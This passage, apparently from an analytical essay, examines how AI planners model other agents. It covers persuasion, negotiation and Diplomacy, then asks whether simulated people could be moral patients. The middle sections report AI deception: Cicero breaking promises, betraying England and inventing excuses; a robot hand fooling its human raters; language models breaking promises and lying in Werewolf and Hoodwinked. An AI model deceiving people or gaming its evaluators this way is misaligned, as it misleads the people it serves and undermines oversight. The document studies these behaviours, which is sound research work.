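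Other tests have produced conflicting results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters after receiving demographic information about the listener, but also large studies that found little benefit from such targeting. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were generally more persuasive than generic ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the results differ because researchers use personal information in different ways. Some messages merely signal that they are tailored, while others address what drives a person's behaviour.

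A fast writer may also be able to make up for not knowing its listener by offering more arguments. Suppose that only one of 40 arguments would convince a particular listener. A persuader that picks 12 at random has a 30 per cent chance of including it, so knowing the listener would help a lot. If it has room for 37, the chance rises to 92.5 per cent, and knowing the listener would help much less. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as one possible reason why more claims persuade more people, though their data cannot separate it from other explanations.

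### When a richer model pays

A model of another agent is more useful when the planner meets that agent repeatedly, because it can reuse the model. In the poker example, knowing that the opponent always calls is worth 25 chips a hand. If learning this costs the equivalent of 500 chips, the planner recovers that cost after 20 hands, provided the opponent does not change strategy before then.

Modelling another agent can also help more when that agent is unfamiliar. Even the best off-belief Hanabi agents scored much lower with an agent trained to imitate humans than with a partner from their own training run. But the planner needs some evidence about the unfamiliar agent. Sequeira and colleagues found that the embeddings they tested clearly helped only when the system had already watched the teammate. Modelling beliefs and desires may be most useful when conditions change, because a planner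 can recombine them to predict behaviour it has never observed.

Joint gains give both sides a reason to understand each other. In the car negotiations, the two sides' scores added up to 1.096 when neither knew the other's preferences and 1.148 when both did. The language models in Li and colleagues' study left about a fifth of the available value unclaimed, so better models of the other side could still bring considerable gains if negotiators learned to use them.

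The last condition is cheap computation. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, simulating ten drafts instead of four raised the gain only slightly but used more than twice as many tokens. If tokens cost almost nothing, even that small improvement is worthwhile.

Falling costs also weaken the pressure to keep models simple. A planner gains nothing from giving its simulated buyer a childhood or a fear of debt if these never change the buyer's offers, so competition does not favour such details. But a general-purpose language model may add them when it simulates a person, and if the extra words cost almost nothing, the company running it has little reason to remove them.

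## Whether deception requires a model of the victim's beliefs

A seller can bargain honestly without representing what the buyer believes, but lying seems different. If the seller says "Someone else is coming to see it at noon", the aim is to make the buyer believe in a rival who does not exist. Deception might therefore push planners towards richer models of people even where ordinary bargaining does not:

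1. To deceive someone is to plan a change in what they believe.
2. Planning such a change requires representing the belief.
3. Training that rewards successful deception will therefore produce models of beliefs.

### What counts as deception

On the traditional definition, deceiving means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. People usually do it for some further end, such as a higher price. A false statement made by mistake does not count. Neither does breaking a sincere promise, as when a seller agrees to hold an item until Friday but then accepts a better offer on Thursday. If the seller never meant to hold the item, the promise was deceptive from the start. A person can also deceive without lying, and Wongkamjan and colleagues mention top Diplomacy players who do this.

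Bluffing is harder to classify. The poker planner that bluffs with half of its worthless hands follows a mixed strategy, which means it chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. An opponent who knows those probabilities may misjudge a particular hand but has no false belief about the odds.

Some researchers use looser definitions. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which does not require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. A 2025 survey, also titled *AI Deception*, bases its definition on signalling theory from studies of animals. A harmless fly with a wasp's stripes misleads birds without planning anything, so on definitions like these the first premise is false.

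Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception in 2023. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates it with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its strength and chooses whether to defend or retreat. A target sees this move but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

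If a weak signaller retreats, the target attacks and the signaller earns 1. If it defends, the target holds off and it earns 2, so its best policy is always to defend. On Ward and colleagues' definition, a weak signaller that does this deceives the target about the proposition "the signaller is strong", because three conditions hold:

- The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision. If the target were certain not to attack anyway, a weak signaller would rather retreat and earn 3.
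- The target falsely believes the proposition. It acts as if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and would have acted differently if it had seen that the signaller was weak.
- The signaller does not believe the proposition.

These conditions refer only to behaviour, and the intention concerns the target's decision, not its belief. In this game the signaller always defends, so its move carries no information and the target's probability for "strong" stays at 0.9.

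### Lies learned from their results

The signaller in Sahbane and colleagues' experiments learned its policy by playing many games and keeping what earned reward. It learned to deceive in both the war game and a second game, where it sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports one to the target, who then bets on what the true number is. The signaller usually gains from a correct bet, but in one game in ten it gains more if the target bets on a particular wrong number. It learned to misreport in those games, and the target still did best by trusting it. The signaller needs only a rule for what to report in each situation, and that rule doesn't have to represent what the target believes.

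To prevent this, the researchers added a check that rejects deceptive policies. The check has to model what the target believes, which the deceiver did not need to do.

Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, rewarding it when people watching through a camera approved. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. Park, Goldstein and colleagues note that the system did this without being aware of the people judging it.

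A seller could learn to tell the story about the noon visitor in the same way. Suppose the price is 70 and the cost is 40, and buyers accept 80 per cent of the time after hearing the story and 50 per cent of the time otherwise. The story raises the average profit from 15 to 24. A seller who keeps one running total for mornings with the story and another for mornings without it will discover this and tell the story every day.

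The second premise is therefore false as a general rule, but representing the victim's belief still helps when conditions change. If the buyer has just had breakfast with the supposed rival, a seller who represents what she knows can predict that the story will fail, while the seller with two totals will tell it anyway.

### Planning a false impression

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulate a buyer who can deceive a seller at the first attempt. The buyer first chooses a free piece of fruit, either an apple at one end of a corridor or an orange at the other, and only has to walk to it. The seller watches, infers which fruit she prefers, and sets prices for a second piece. Her values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

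Suppose a buyer values an orange at 9.5 and an apple at 0.5, and the orange is 9 steps away and the apple 1. Walking to the orange gains her 0.5, but the seller then infers that she values oranges highly and charges 9 for the next one, so she gains only another 0.5. If she takes the apple instead, she loses 0.5. If the seller then charges 5 for an orange, she gains 4.5, for a total of 4 instead of 1.

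To plan this, the buyer simulates what the seller would infer from each choice and what prices the seller would then set. Her model of the seller includes a real but narrow model of belief, the seller's probability distribution over her preferences, along with a rule for setting prices.

A more sophisticated seller expects the trick and ignores the buyer's choice when the apple is very close. Even a buyer who anticipates this can do little to deceive the seller. When deception is possible, each side therefore benefits from a better model of the other, but in this game the benefit soon levels off. Alon and colleagues also cite earlier simulations in which agents who overestimated each other's sophistication became too suspicious to trust each other and earned less.

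They call this deception model-based because the buyer targets the seller's inferences. They contrast it with model-free deception, which an agent learns by trial and error, and they classify Cicero's concealment of information as model-free.

### The dispute over Cicero

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful", and one of its developers wrote that it would "never intentionally backstab". Park, Goldstein and colleagues searched the game transcripts and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar". They argue that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and that the speaker must then keep it.

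Cicero bases each message on the orders it currently plans, but it replans after every message and has no rule that makes it keep an earlier promise. Playing France in one game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of units, then proposed to Germany that they attack England. A change of plan could explain this, though Cicero still left England with a false belief.

Another example from the same game is harder to explain that way. Cicero first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. Park, Goldstein and colleagues call this premeditated, because the plan to betray England came before the promise.

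One possible explanation is that Cicero's planner chooses orders only for the current turn, while the later orders in an intent come from a model that imitates people. Cicero could therefore have promised future help because people in its position often do, without the planner having adopted or rejected the promise. Settling this would require both the messages and the intents behind them.

Some of Cicero's false statements had nothing to do with orders. After a technical failure kept it from playing for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park, Goldstein and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by building trust. But Cicero's planner does not represent trust, so the dialogue model was more likely imitating a common human excuse.

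*AI Finds A Way*, by Markus Zijlstra, describes a more effective excuse. When Cicero planned to attack a player, it drafted messages that were honest about the attack. Its filter rejected them all because sending them would have hurt its position, so Cicero said nothing. On the next turn, it quite often apologized for not seeing the player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes Cicero learned this from people, who often say it after a silence. Players often accepted the excuse and kept working with Cicero, as long as it did not use the excuse repeatedly on the same person.

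In this case, a design intended to prevent false statements about plans led to silence, and imitation then produced a lie to explain the silence. Neither step required Cicero to represent what the player believed. However, the filter predicts how a message will change the recipient's orders, so it could favour a misleading message that gets England to leave a region undefended. This comes close to Ward and colleagues' first condition, which also concerns the victim's decision.

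Diplodocus, which plays without messages, misled Zijlstra through its moves. After entering one of Austria's home centres, it repeatedly supported Zijlstra's Austrian units when the support had no tactical use. Zijlstra took this as an offer to cooperate and left a small opening, and Diplodocus attacked at once. Diplodocus may have planned the friendly moves as a trap, or it may have chosen each one because it seemed best at the time.

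### How often Cicero broke its word

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often Cicero deceived people across 24 games between human players and copies of Cicero. A program extracted promised moves from the messages and compared them with the final orders. A promised move missing from the orders counted as a broken commitment, whether the player had lied or changed plans without saying so. The human players also marked the messages they received that they thought were lies.

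| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Marked as lies by the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | Not applicable |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 0.8% | 14.4% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | Not applicable |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke fewer detected commitments than they did. They knew they were playing against bots, which may have made them more suspicious. They were also poor at spotting lies, and caught only five of the 45 lies they told each other. Marking the same share of messages at random would have caught about three.

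The measure of broken commitments is rough. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it found 71 per cent of the real cases. It also missed deception that did not involve a specific move, such as when one person insincerely accepted an alliance that Cicero had proposed. It would not have counted the excuse about the unread message either. The results therefore do not contradict the examples from the transcripts, but they cast doubt on the description of Cicero as an expert liar compared with people.

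Cicero's attempts to persuade people succeeded about half as often as people's attempts to persuade each other. People's attempts to persuade Cicero succeeded only 8.6 per cent of the time. A persuasive suggestion can be honest, so these figures do not measure lying.

### Language models that break promises

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises that four general-purpose language models made in Diplomacy, with each model playing eight games as France. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises and another judged whether the next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 per cent of its promises on average and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 per cent. These rates are per promise, so they cannot be compared with the per-message rates in the table.

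The models broke 60 to 78 per cent of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units, but only 10 to 30 per cent of their promises not to interfere. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that staying out of the way is easier than coordinating an attack. Across the models they tested, 6 to 14 per cent of orders were invalid, and support orders were especially error-prone. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some apparent betrayals may have been mistakes.

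### Werewolf and other hidden-role games

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who kill someone each night. By day, everyone discusses who the werewolves are and votes to eliminate a suspect. A werewolf therefore has to keep the others from believing that it is a werewolf.

*WOLF* (2025) has both the speaker and the other players judge whether each statement is deceptive. According to *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), language models playing werewolves made deceptive statements on 31 per cent of turns, and the other players' judgements were about 52 per cent accurate overall. If that figure covers all statements, calling every statement honest would have been more accurate. The judgements were scored against the speakers' own reports of whether they were honest, which is a weak standard. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which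 studies the similar game Among Us, cites evidence that reasoning models are often better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

These results do not show that the models understood their victims, because a plausible denial can work on almost anyone. In *Hoodwinked*, another game of this kind, GPT-4 played a killer whom a witness had seen. It claimed to have been in the bathroom the whole time and accused the witness of framing it, a reply that would suit most accusations.

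In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave LLM agents playing Werewolf explicit beliefs about the other players' hidden roles. A separate program stored a probability for each role each player might have and updated it from events in the game. In 200 pairs of games, the villagers' side won 20.5 per cent of games without these beliefs and 39.0 per cent with them.

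The reason is unclear. Players' actions matched those recommended on the basis of the beliefs only about 21 per cent of the time. Oddly, the villagers' side benefited more when only the werewolves received the beliefs than when only the villagers' side did. The beliefs were probabilities of hidden roles, and the werewolves already knew who their teammates were. To deceive the villagers, they would have needed to know how much each villager suspected them, which these probabilities do not show. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model of the victim's beliefs helps an agent deceive.

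Newer tools measure the victims' beliefs more directly. *Confident at the moment of action* describes MafiaScope, which asks players of a similar game after every public statement what they believe, and relates their answers to their later votes. It questions a copy of each player, so the questions cannot affect the game. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures how an accusation in Werewolf changes observers' beliefs about both the accuser and the accused. Researchers could compare such measurements with the werewolf's predictions of each villager's suspicion, to see whether werewolves who predict suspicion better survive longer.

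### How much of the victim a lie needs

A deceiver that models its victim's beliefs often needs to represent only one of them. In Alon and colleagues' work, a buyer had to make the seller underestimate how much the buyer liked oranges. In a test that Park, Goldstein and colleagues describe, a burglar asks which of two rooms holds the expensive item, and GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room 98 per cent of the time. The deception requires only that the burglar be wrong about the room, so a system could pass the test without modelling his beliefs, by following a rule such as "tell thieves the opposite".

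Deceiving the same person repeatedly also requires some record of trust. Suppose an ally believes a planner with probability 0.8, and being caught in a lie halves that probability. A lie that gains 10 if believed has an expected gain of 8 the first time but only 4 after the planner has been caught once, and the ally is also half as likely to believe honest proposals. The planner needs only one number for each relationship to calculate this. Cicero might have needed only to count how often it had already used its excuse about the unread message on that player.

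A betrayed ally may also be angry enough to take revenge even when doing so hurts its own position. A planner can allow for this by predicting a higher chance of attack, without simulating the anger. A closer model of feelings might help in a long fraud that depends on the victim's affection, but games about troop movements and secret roles do not test that. Even in such a fraud, the fraudster might need to know little more than that the victim is lonely and which messages got a reply.

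## Whether a model of a person could be a moral patient

Most of the agent models described so far are too simple to raise concerns about their welfare. But a person simulated in detail might be a moral patient, a being that matters morally for its own sake. If so, a planner could seriously harm the simulated person without affecting anyone outside the computer.

*Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes his example of mindcrime, in which an AI simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) uses an analogy with astronomy to explain how this could happen by accident. Early astronomers predicted the planets' movements with cycles and epicycles that did not much resemble the real solar system. Later astronomers calculated where each planet would be from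 moment to moment, accurately enough to deduce Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. An AI seeking better predictions about people may likewise move from rough rules to simulations, and the most accurate simulation may be detailed enough to be a person.

Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this the problem of sapient models. The argument has four premises:

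1. Running the right computation is enough to produce a mind, whatever hardware runs it.
2. Accurate prediction of people favours detailed models of them.
3. Some of those models would carry out the right computation.
4. Planners run many models and discard them, and some of the simulated people would be in distress.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that considers trillions of hypotheses about people, where each hypothesis is itself a person who dies when the evidence rules it out.

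A model of a person could be a moral patient without being the same person as the original. Arbital gives the example of a model of an unhappy man called Fred. The model might have different memories and a different job from Fred's, but if it could suffer, its suffering would matter.

### Whether computation is enough

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, accept the first premise. They think a silicon processor could have conscious experiences if it implemented the right structures and processes. For support, they refer readers to the philosopher David Chalmers, who has imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. The person would behave as before and report no change. If consciousness required living neurons, it would have to fade or vanish at some point while the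 person insisted that everything was normal, which Chalmers finds implausible.

Others think that biology matters, and *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes several such views. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on the causal powers of biological mechanisms, so computation alone cannot produce it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks it arises from structural features of the brain that current neural network designs cannot easily replicate. Ned Block, also a philosopher, thinks it is not yet settled whether consciousness depends on computational roles, on biology, or on both.

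If Seth is right, simulating a buyer does not make her conscious, just as simulating a storm does not make anything wet. People who accept the first premise would instead compare her to a simulated calculator, which really does add.

Chalmers's argument is little help in deciding which comparison fits planners' models, because it concerns a part-by-part copy of a whole brain, and no planner's model of a buyer is anything like that. Someone could accept that a perfect brain simulation would be conscious and still doubt that any existing agent model is. Bostrom and Shulman think that a significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation and complexity. They also note that many theories of consciousness, read literally, imply that extremely simple systems are slightly conscious, though they think those theories or readings could be wrong.

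### Whether good predictions need detailed people

An efficient planner may be able to predict people without simulating any of them. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts about a buyer, such as whether she is in a hurry, affect the most she will pay. A wasteful planner would simulate all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible buyers. But if each fact raises or lowers her limit by a fixed amount, an efficient planner can calculate her average limit from the probabilities of the ten facts.

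Yudkowsky considers the objection that abstractions like these would keep a model from being conscious. He replies that this would be convenient, but nobody knows it to be true. An element marked "abstract" is still part of the computation, and the system it belongs to might still be sentient. This reply is fair when only part of the model is abstract, because a planner could reduce the buyer's childhood and the weather to a few probabilities and still simulate her thoughts about the offer in detail. It is less convincing when the whole model is an average, as when the program facing a patient or impatient seller averaged over the two kinds without simulating either.

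The astronomical analogy also counts partly against the argument. The astronomers who found Neptune had to track the planets' masses and positions but could ignore their colours and weather. A model keeps only the features that improve its predictions, so the third premise depends on whether those features include whatever makes a person conscious, and in bargaining they may not. The evidence on incentives suggests that planners often gain more from better habits than from richer models of individuals.

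Yudkowsky considers a harder case, in which the AI also has to predict what people say about their own minds. If someone asked a sufficiently good model of him whether it was conscious, it would answer "I am Eliezer Yudkowsky" and claim to have experiences, for much the same reasons that he does. But a language model that has read many people's descriptions of their experiences could produce a similar answer by imitation. The answer alone does not show which process produced it, just as ToMnet's success on the Sally-Anne test did not show how it made its predictions.

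### Whether the feelings belong to the host

A novelist may imagine a character's fear by feeling some of it. It seems natural to say that the fear is the novelist's and the writer and the character are one person with one stream of experience. If a simulated buyer were related to the planner in the same way, her distress would be part of the planner's activity, and there would be no second being to protect.

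This is fairly convincing for human writers, who have only one set of emotions to share with their characters, but a computer might keep its own emotions separate from a character's. Bostrom and Shulman think that digital actors could permissibly play characters who suffer, as human actors do. They make an exception for a kind of "method acting" in which the actor's mind generates an inner character who suffers while the actor feels no discomfort.

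If someone with an enormous memory worked through a simulation of a brain in pain, one sum at a time, they might feel nothing but boredom. Anyone who accepts the first premise of the argument should say that the simulation still produces pain, and that the pain does not belong to the person doing the sums.

The objection also assumes that the host has a mind that can have feelings. If the planner has no mind, either the simulated buyer feels the distress or nobody does.

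### The dispute over characters

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about the characters that language models play, such as a user's companion. In 2025, Jonathan Birch argued that the companion who seems to persist throughout a conversation is an illusion. Keeling and Street describe his argument and oppose it in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026).

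Birch points out that every step in a conversation is a separate processing event. One reply might come from a data centre in Vancouver, the next from one in Virginia and the third from one in Texas. Many models also send different inputs through different sub-networks. Only the transcript carries over from one step to the next. He compares this to a new doctor taking over a patient using the old doctor's notes, which does not make the two doctors one person. He thinks there might still be flickers of consciousness within single steps, or a conscious actor behind all the characters.

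Keeling and Street reply that a character emerges in the conversation, as the user and the language model predict each other, and was never inside a particular machine. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern". In the Game of Life, simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, and a small group of cells called a glider appears to move diagonally across it. Someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be without calculating every cell. On this view, a character has mental states if attributing them to it is the best way to make efficient, accurate and robust predictions.

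Two contrasting cases show how demanding the test is.

- Roberta and Callum play a queen and a bard in *Dungeons & Dragons*. Callum can predict the queen from her desire for order at court, but he can do at least as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants to play the queen convincingly and have fun. Thinking about Roberta also works when she steps out of the role. Two minds therefore explain the game better than four, and the queen has no mind of her own.
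- In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball and names it Wilson. Physics predicts everything the ball does. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two would have no reason to agree about what Wilson was thinking, because nothing Wilson did could correct either of them.

Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character differs from both. Unlike Wilson, it answers back, so two users with the same wrong expectation would revise that expectation in the same way. Unlike the queen, it has no Roberta behind it. They see little evidence that the underlying language model has a unified mind, especially when several models contribute to one conversation. The character can also persist through a change of machine, like the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role passed from one man to another. If a user scolds a chatbot for being condescending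 and it then apologizes more readily, the scolding has shaped its later behaviour, whichever machine wrote the apology. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* also disputes Birch's claim.

Keeling and Street present this as a plausible case that depends on Dennett's view of mental states, which they do not try to prove. Someone who thinks, as Block does, that a mind requires the right kind of inner processing could accept all their predictions and still deny that the character has a mind. They also take no position on whether characters are conscious. They think their argument clearly bears on moral status only if agency or social relationships can ground that status.

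### A rollout with no user

Keeling and Street do not discuss planners, so applying their view to a rollout goes beyond their claims. In Liu and colleagues' simulated negotiations, a language model plays the buyer and no person takes part. The absence of a person does not by itself rule out a mind, because Keeling and Street allow a second language model to take the user's place.

A bigger obstacle is that the buyer's behaviour may have a simpler explanation than a mind. Keeling and Street doubt that a chatbot told only "You are a pirate" has a mind, since the instruction and the model's training already explain the pirate talk. The behaviour of many simulated buyers is about as easy to explain. If a buyer offers 50, then 52, then 54, the rule "add 2" predicts the next offer at least as well as any account of what she wants.

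The planner's instructions can explain even more. For example, Liu and colleagues' simulated buyer may accept a price of 58 only because of the instruction to be optimistic on the planner's behalf. Someone who attributed her decision to eagerness would mispredict her behavior when the instruction changed. She resembles Roberta's queen in this way, but the analogy is imperfect because Roberta has a mind of her own and the planner may not.

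Other rollouts would be harder to explain without attributing mental states to the buyer. Suppose the seller calls the buyer's first offer insulting, and the buyer becomes curt, rejects a price she would have accepted a moment earlier, and warms up only after an apology. The shortest accurate explanation might then be that she resents the insult. On Keeling and Street's view, this would be some reason to say that she has a mind, though only for a few turns. The longest rollouts in the earlier ten-turn example contain only four replies from the buyer, so one state has little time to affect the next.

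If such buyers did have minds, their number would matter. Five rollouts that start from the same real conversation share a past but cannot affect each other, so they would presumably contain five short-lived characters. Bostrom and Shulman think that, other things being equal, even two identical runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one.

### Indicators of consciousness

Researchers can look for consciousness without settling which theory is right by listing features that different theories associate with it and checking whether a system has them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts the theories into five levels by the kind of description each theory treats as critical. The paper assesses whole AI systems. The right-hand column of the table extends its levels to a buyer simulated by a language model, and is not the paper's assessment.

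| Level | What matters for consciousness | Simulated buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | What the system says and does | Can describe her distress convincingly |
| Computational | How the system processes information | Depends mostly on the language model that plays her |
| Intrinsic causal structure | How the physical parts affect each other | Same chips as for the planner's own lines |
| Organismic | The organization of a living body | None |
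| Organism and environment | A body's active engagement with its surroundings | Only an exchange of text |

An example at the computational level shows why the host and the agent model need separate assessments. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a central workspace makes it available to many specialized processes. If a language model had such a workspace, the workspace would be there whether the model was writing a buyer's complaint or a weather report. Finding it would therefore be evidence about the network, but would not show that the buyer is a separate subject.

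A simulated person can also have an organization that the host's hardware lacks, as a chess program can have a plan although no single chip does. For example, a designer could add a workspace that connects the separately stored mental states of Ma and colleagues' simulated user. The workspace might matter to moral status on theories based on computation, but it would make no difference on theories based only on the physical causal structure of the chips.

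Chandaria and colleagues weight the evidence at each level by a person's confidence that the level is the critical one, so two people who agree on the evidence can reach very different probabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both think a simulated buyer has a 0.9 chance of meeting the behavioural requirement, a 0.1 chance of meeting the computational one and no chance of meeting the others. The first person gives the behavioural level a weight of 0.6 and the computational level 0.3, so the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.57. The second gives them weights of 0.05 and 0.35, and gets 0.08.

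When Chandaria and colleagues applied their model to current language models, the results ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the model is to its assumptions and does not estimate the probability that the language models are conscious. They also found that evidence about fine-grained organization carries more weight than surface evidence, so a simulated buyer's moving account of her distress should count as only weak evidence of consciousness.

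### From "is upset" to suffering

To suffer, a model of a person would have to be sentient, not just conscious. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar follow the common distinction between consciousness, which is having experiences of any kind, and sentience, which is having experiences that feel good or bad.

If a planner's model of a buyer labels her as upset, the label is weak evidence that the model is a moral patient. Suppose the planner puts the chance that she will accept an offer at 60 per cent, and the label lowers it to 30. An entry saying that her bank is closed could have the same effect in the same calculation. A doctor's note that a patient's pain is eight out of ten also represents suffering without containing any.

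Keeling and Street cite a 2026 study that found that a language model internally represents the emotion relevant at each point in a dialogue. These representations do not by themselves track how any particular person or character feels, although the network may do so using earlier text. Finding a representation of distress would therefore not establish whether it concerned the real buyer, the simulated buyer or the assistant, or whether any of them felt distress.

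The simulated buyer could suffer only if the state were bad for her, rather than useful information for the planner. Such a state might distract her from her other goals, lead her to give up part of a bargain to end it, or keep affecting her after its cause had gone. A language model can write that all of this is happening when none of it is, so the evidence would have to come from the processing that produces her words. On a view like Seth's, even a state with all these effects would not be felt unless the system had the right biology.

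If simulated people could suffer, running the simulation faster would not reduce the harm. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a computation produces the same experience when it runs in half the time. On that view, a planner that simulated an hour-long quarrel in two seconds would create an hour of whatever distress the quarrel contained.

Whether discarding a simulated person is a further harm depends on what makes death bad. Arbital describes stopping and erasing a conscious program as murder. Someone who thinks death is bad mainly because of pain, fear or unfinished plans would see less harm in discarding a simulated buyer who had no plans beyond the sale and never knew she would end. Stopping a program also may not be permanent, because a system like the one from Ma and colleagues can restore a saved state.

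### Desires, agency and relationships

Some philosophers think that a being can matter morally without being conscious. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom cite Shelly Kagan's discussion of AI systems that are unconscious but act as agents. If a system with desires has interests, frustrating those interests may wrong it even if it feels nothing.

Whether an agent model could be a moral patient depends largely on what counts as a desire. In Bayesian theory of mind, the simulated student's desires and beliefs are only a few numbers, but together they determine where he walks. If nothing more is required, the student is a moral patient whose desire is frustrated whenever the model sends him to an empty parking spot. Few people would accept this, which is a reason to require more, such as the ability to reflect on one's desires or make lasting plans.

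Howells-Whitaker and Lazar propose a much stricter standard. They use the philosopher John Rawls's account of a person, which is based on two capacities. The first is a sense of justice, which means being able to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second is being able to have a conception of what is good in life and pursue it. They argue that an AI system could in principle have both without being sentient, although they think no current system does.

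This account is unlikely to cover the people simulated in a rollout, because both capacities must be exercised over a long period. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that a copy of a language model running for only a few minutes could be sentient, but they doubt that "momentary personhood" makes sense. A planner with a lasting memory and stable commitments would be a better candidate for personhood than the buyers it simulates and discards.

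Other philosophers, including Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, have defended views that base moral status on social relationships. Such views could cover a chatbot that someone has talked to every day for a year. A simulated buyer that nobody has interacted with has no such relationship, except perhaps with the simulated seller.

The strongest case that the people in a planner's rollouts have moral status therefore depends on brief experiences being enough for it, and that case is also the hardest to check.

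### Testing for what is not a person

Yudkowsky proposes to avoid mindcrime without first solving the whole problem of consciousness. Before the AI ran a model, a program would check it using what he calls a nonperson predicate, which returns either "Definitely not a person" or "Don't know" (Yudkowsky, 2015, *Nonperson predicate*). The predicate may return "Don't know" for any number of things that are not people, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for someone who is. The AI would run only the models found to be definitely not people.

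A safe predicate is easy to write if it doesn't have to be useful. For example, one that approves only rocks never makes a dangerous mistake, but no one could build an AI from what it allows. In 2008, Yudkowsky admitted that he had no nontrivial example of a safe predicate.

Arbital gives three reasons why it is hard to find a useful test for showing that a program is not a person. First, philosophers disagree deeply about which programs are conscious. Second, approving a whole class of programs is unsafe if the class is flexible enough to carry out any computation. Even a simulation of gravity could in principle contain bodies whose movements worked as a computer, and that computer could run a person. Third, an AI that needs accurate predictions will look for the best model that the test allows, which may turn out to be a person in a form the designers did not foresee.

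We can try the idea on three of the models described earlier. Suppose a model passes a simple test only if it consists of a few numbers and a fixed formula that updates them.

The probability distribution over patient and impatient sellers passes the test. It has two probabilities and two refusal rates, and the calculation fits on one line, so almost anyone would agree that it is not a person. As with the lookup table of human behaviour, though, the test would also have to cover how the developer obtained the stored numbers.

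For the network that predicts hidden cards in Hanabi, the answer is "Don't know", because it contains far more than a few numbers and nobody designed its internal states one by one. But it learned only from games that programs played among themselves, and it outputs only probabilities for cards. It is hard to see how feeling distress would help it predict a hidden card. A second rule could allow small networks that have learned only from such games. That seems safe, but it would rest on a judgement about what training is likely to produce, and Yudkowsky wants a guarantee. Such judgements can be wrong about details, as with the cooking agent, which formed a model of its partner that nobody had asked for.

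The answer is also "Don't know" for the language model that plays a negotiator, and no similar rule is available for it. The model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can portray almost any state of mind. Forbidding it to write words like "upset" would change the text, but not necessarily the processing that produces it.

For cases like this, Arbital suggests designing AI systems that do not model human minds in detail. A developer could replace the role-played buyer with a network that estimates only the probability that she will accept a given offer, much as the persuasion experiment described earlier used a network to predict a single number. The planner could not use such a network to simulate the rest of the conversation, because it would not predict what she would say.
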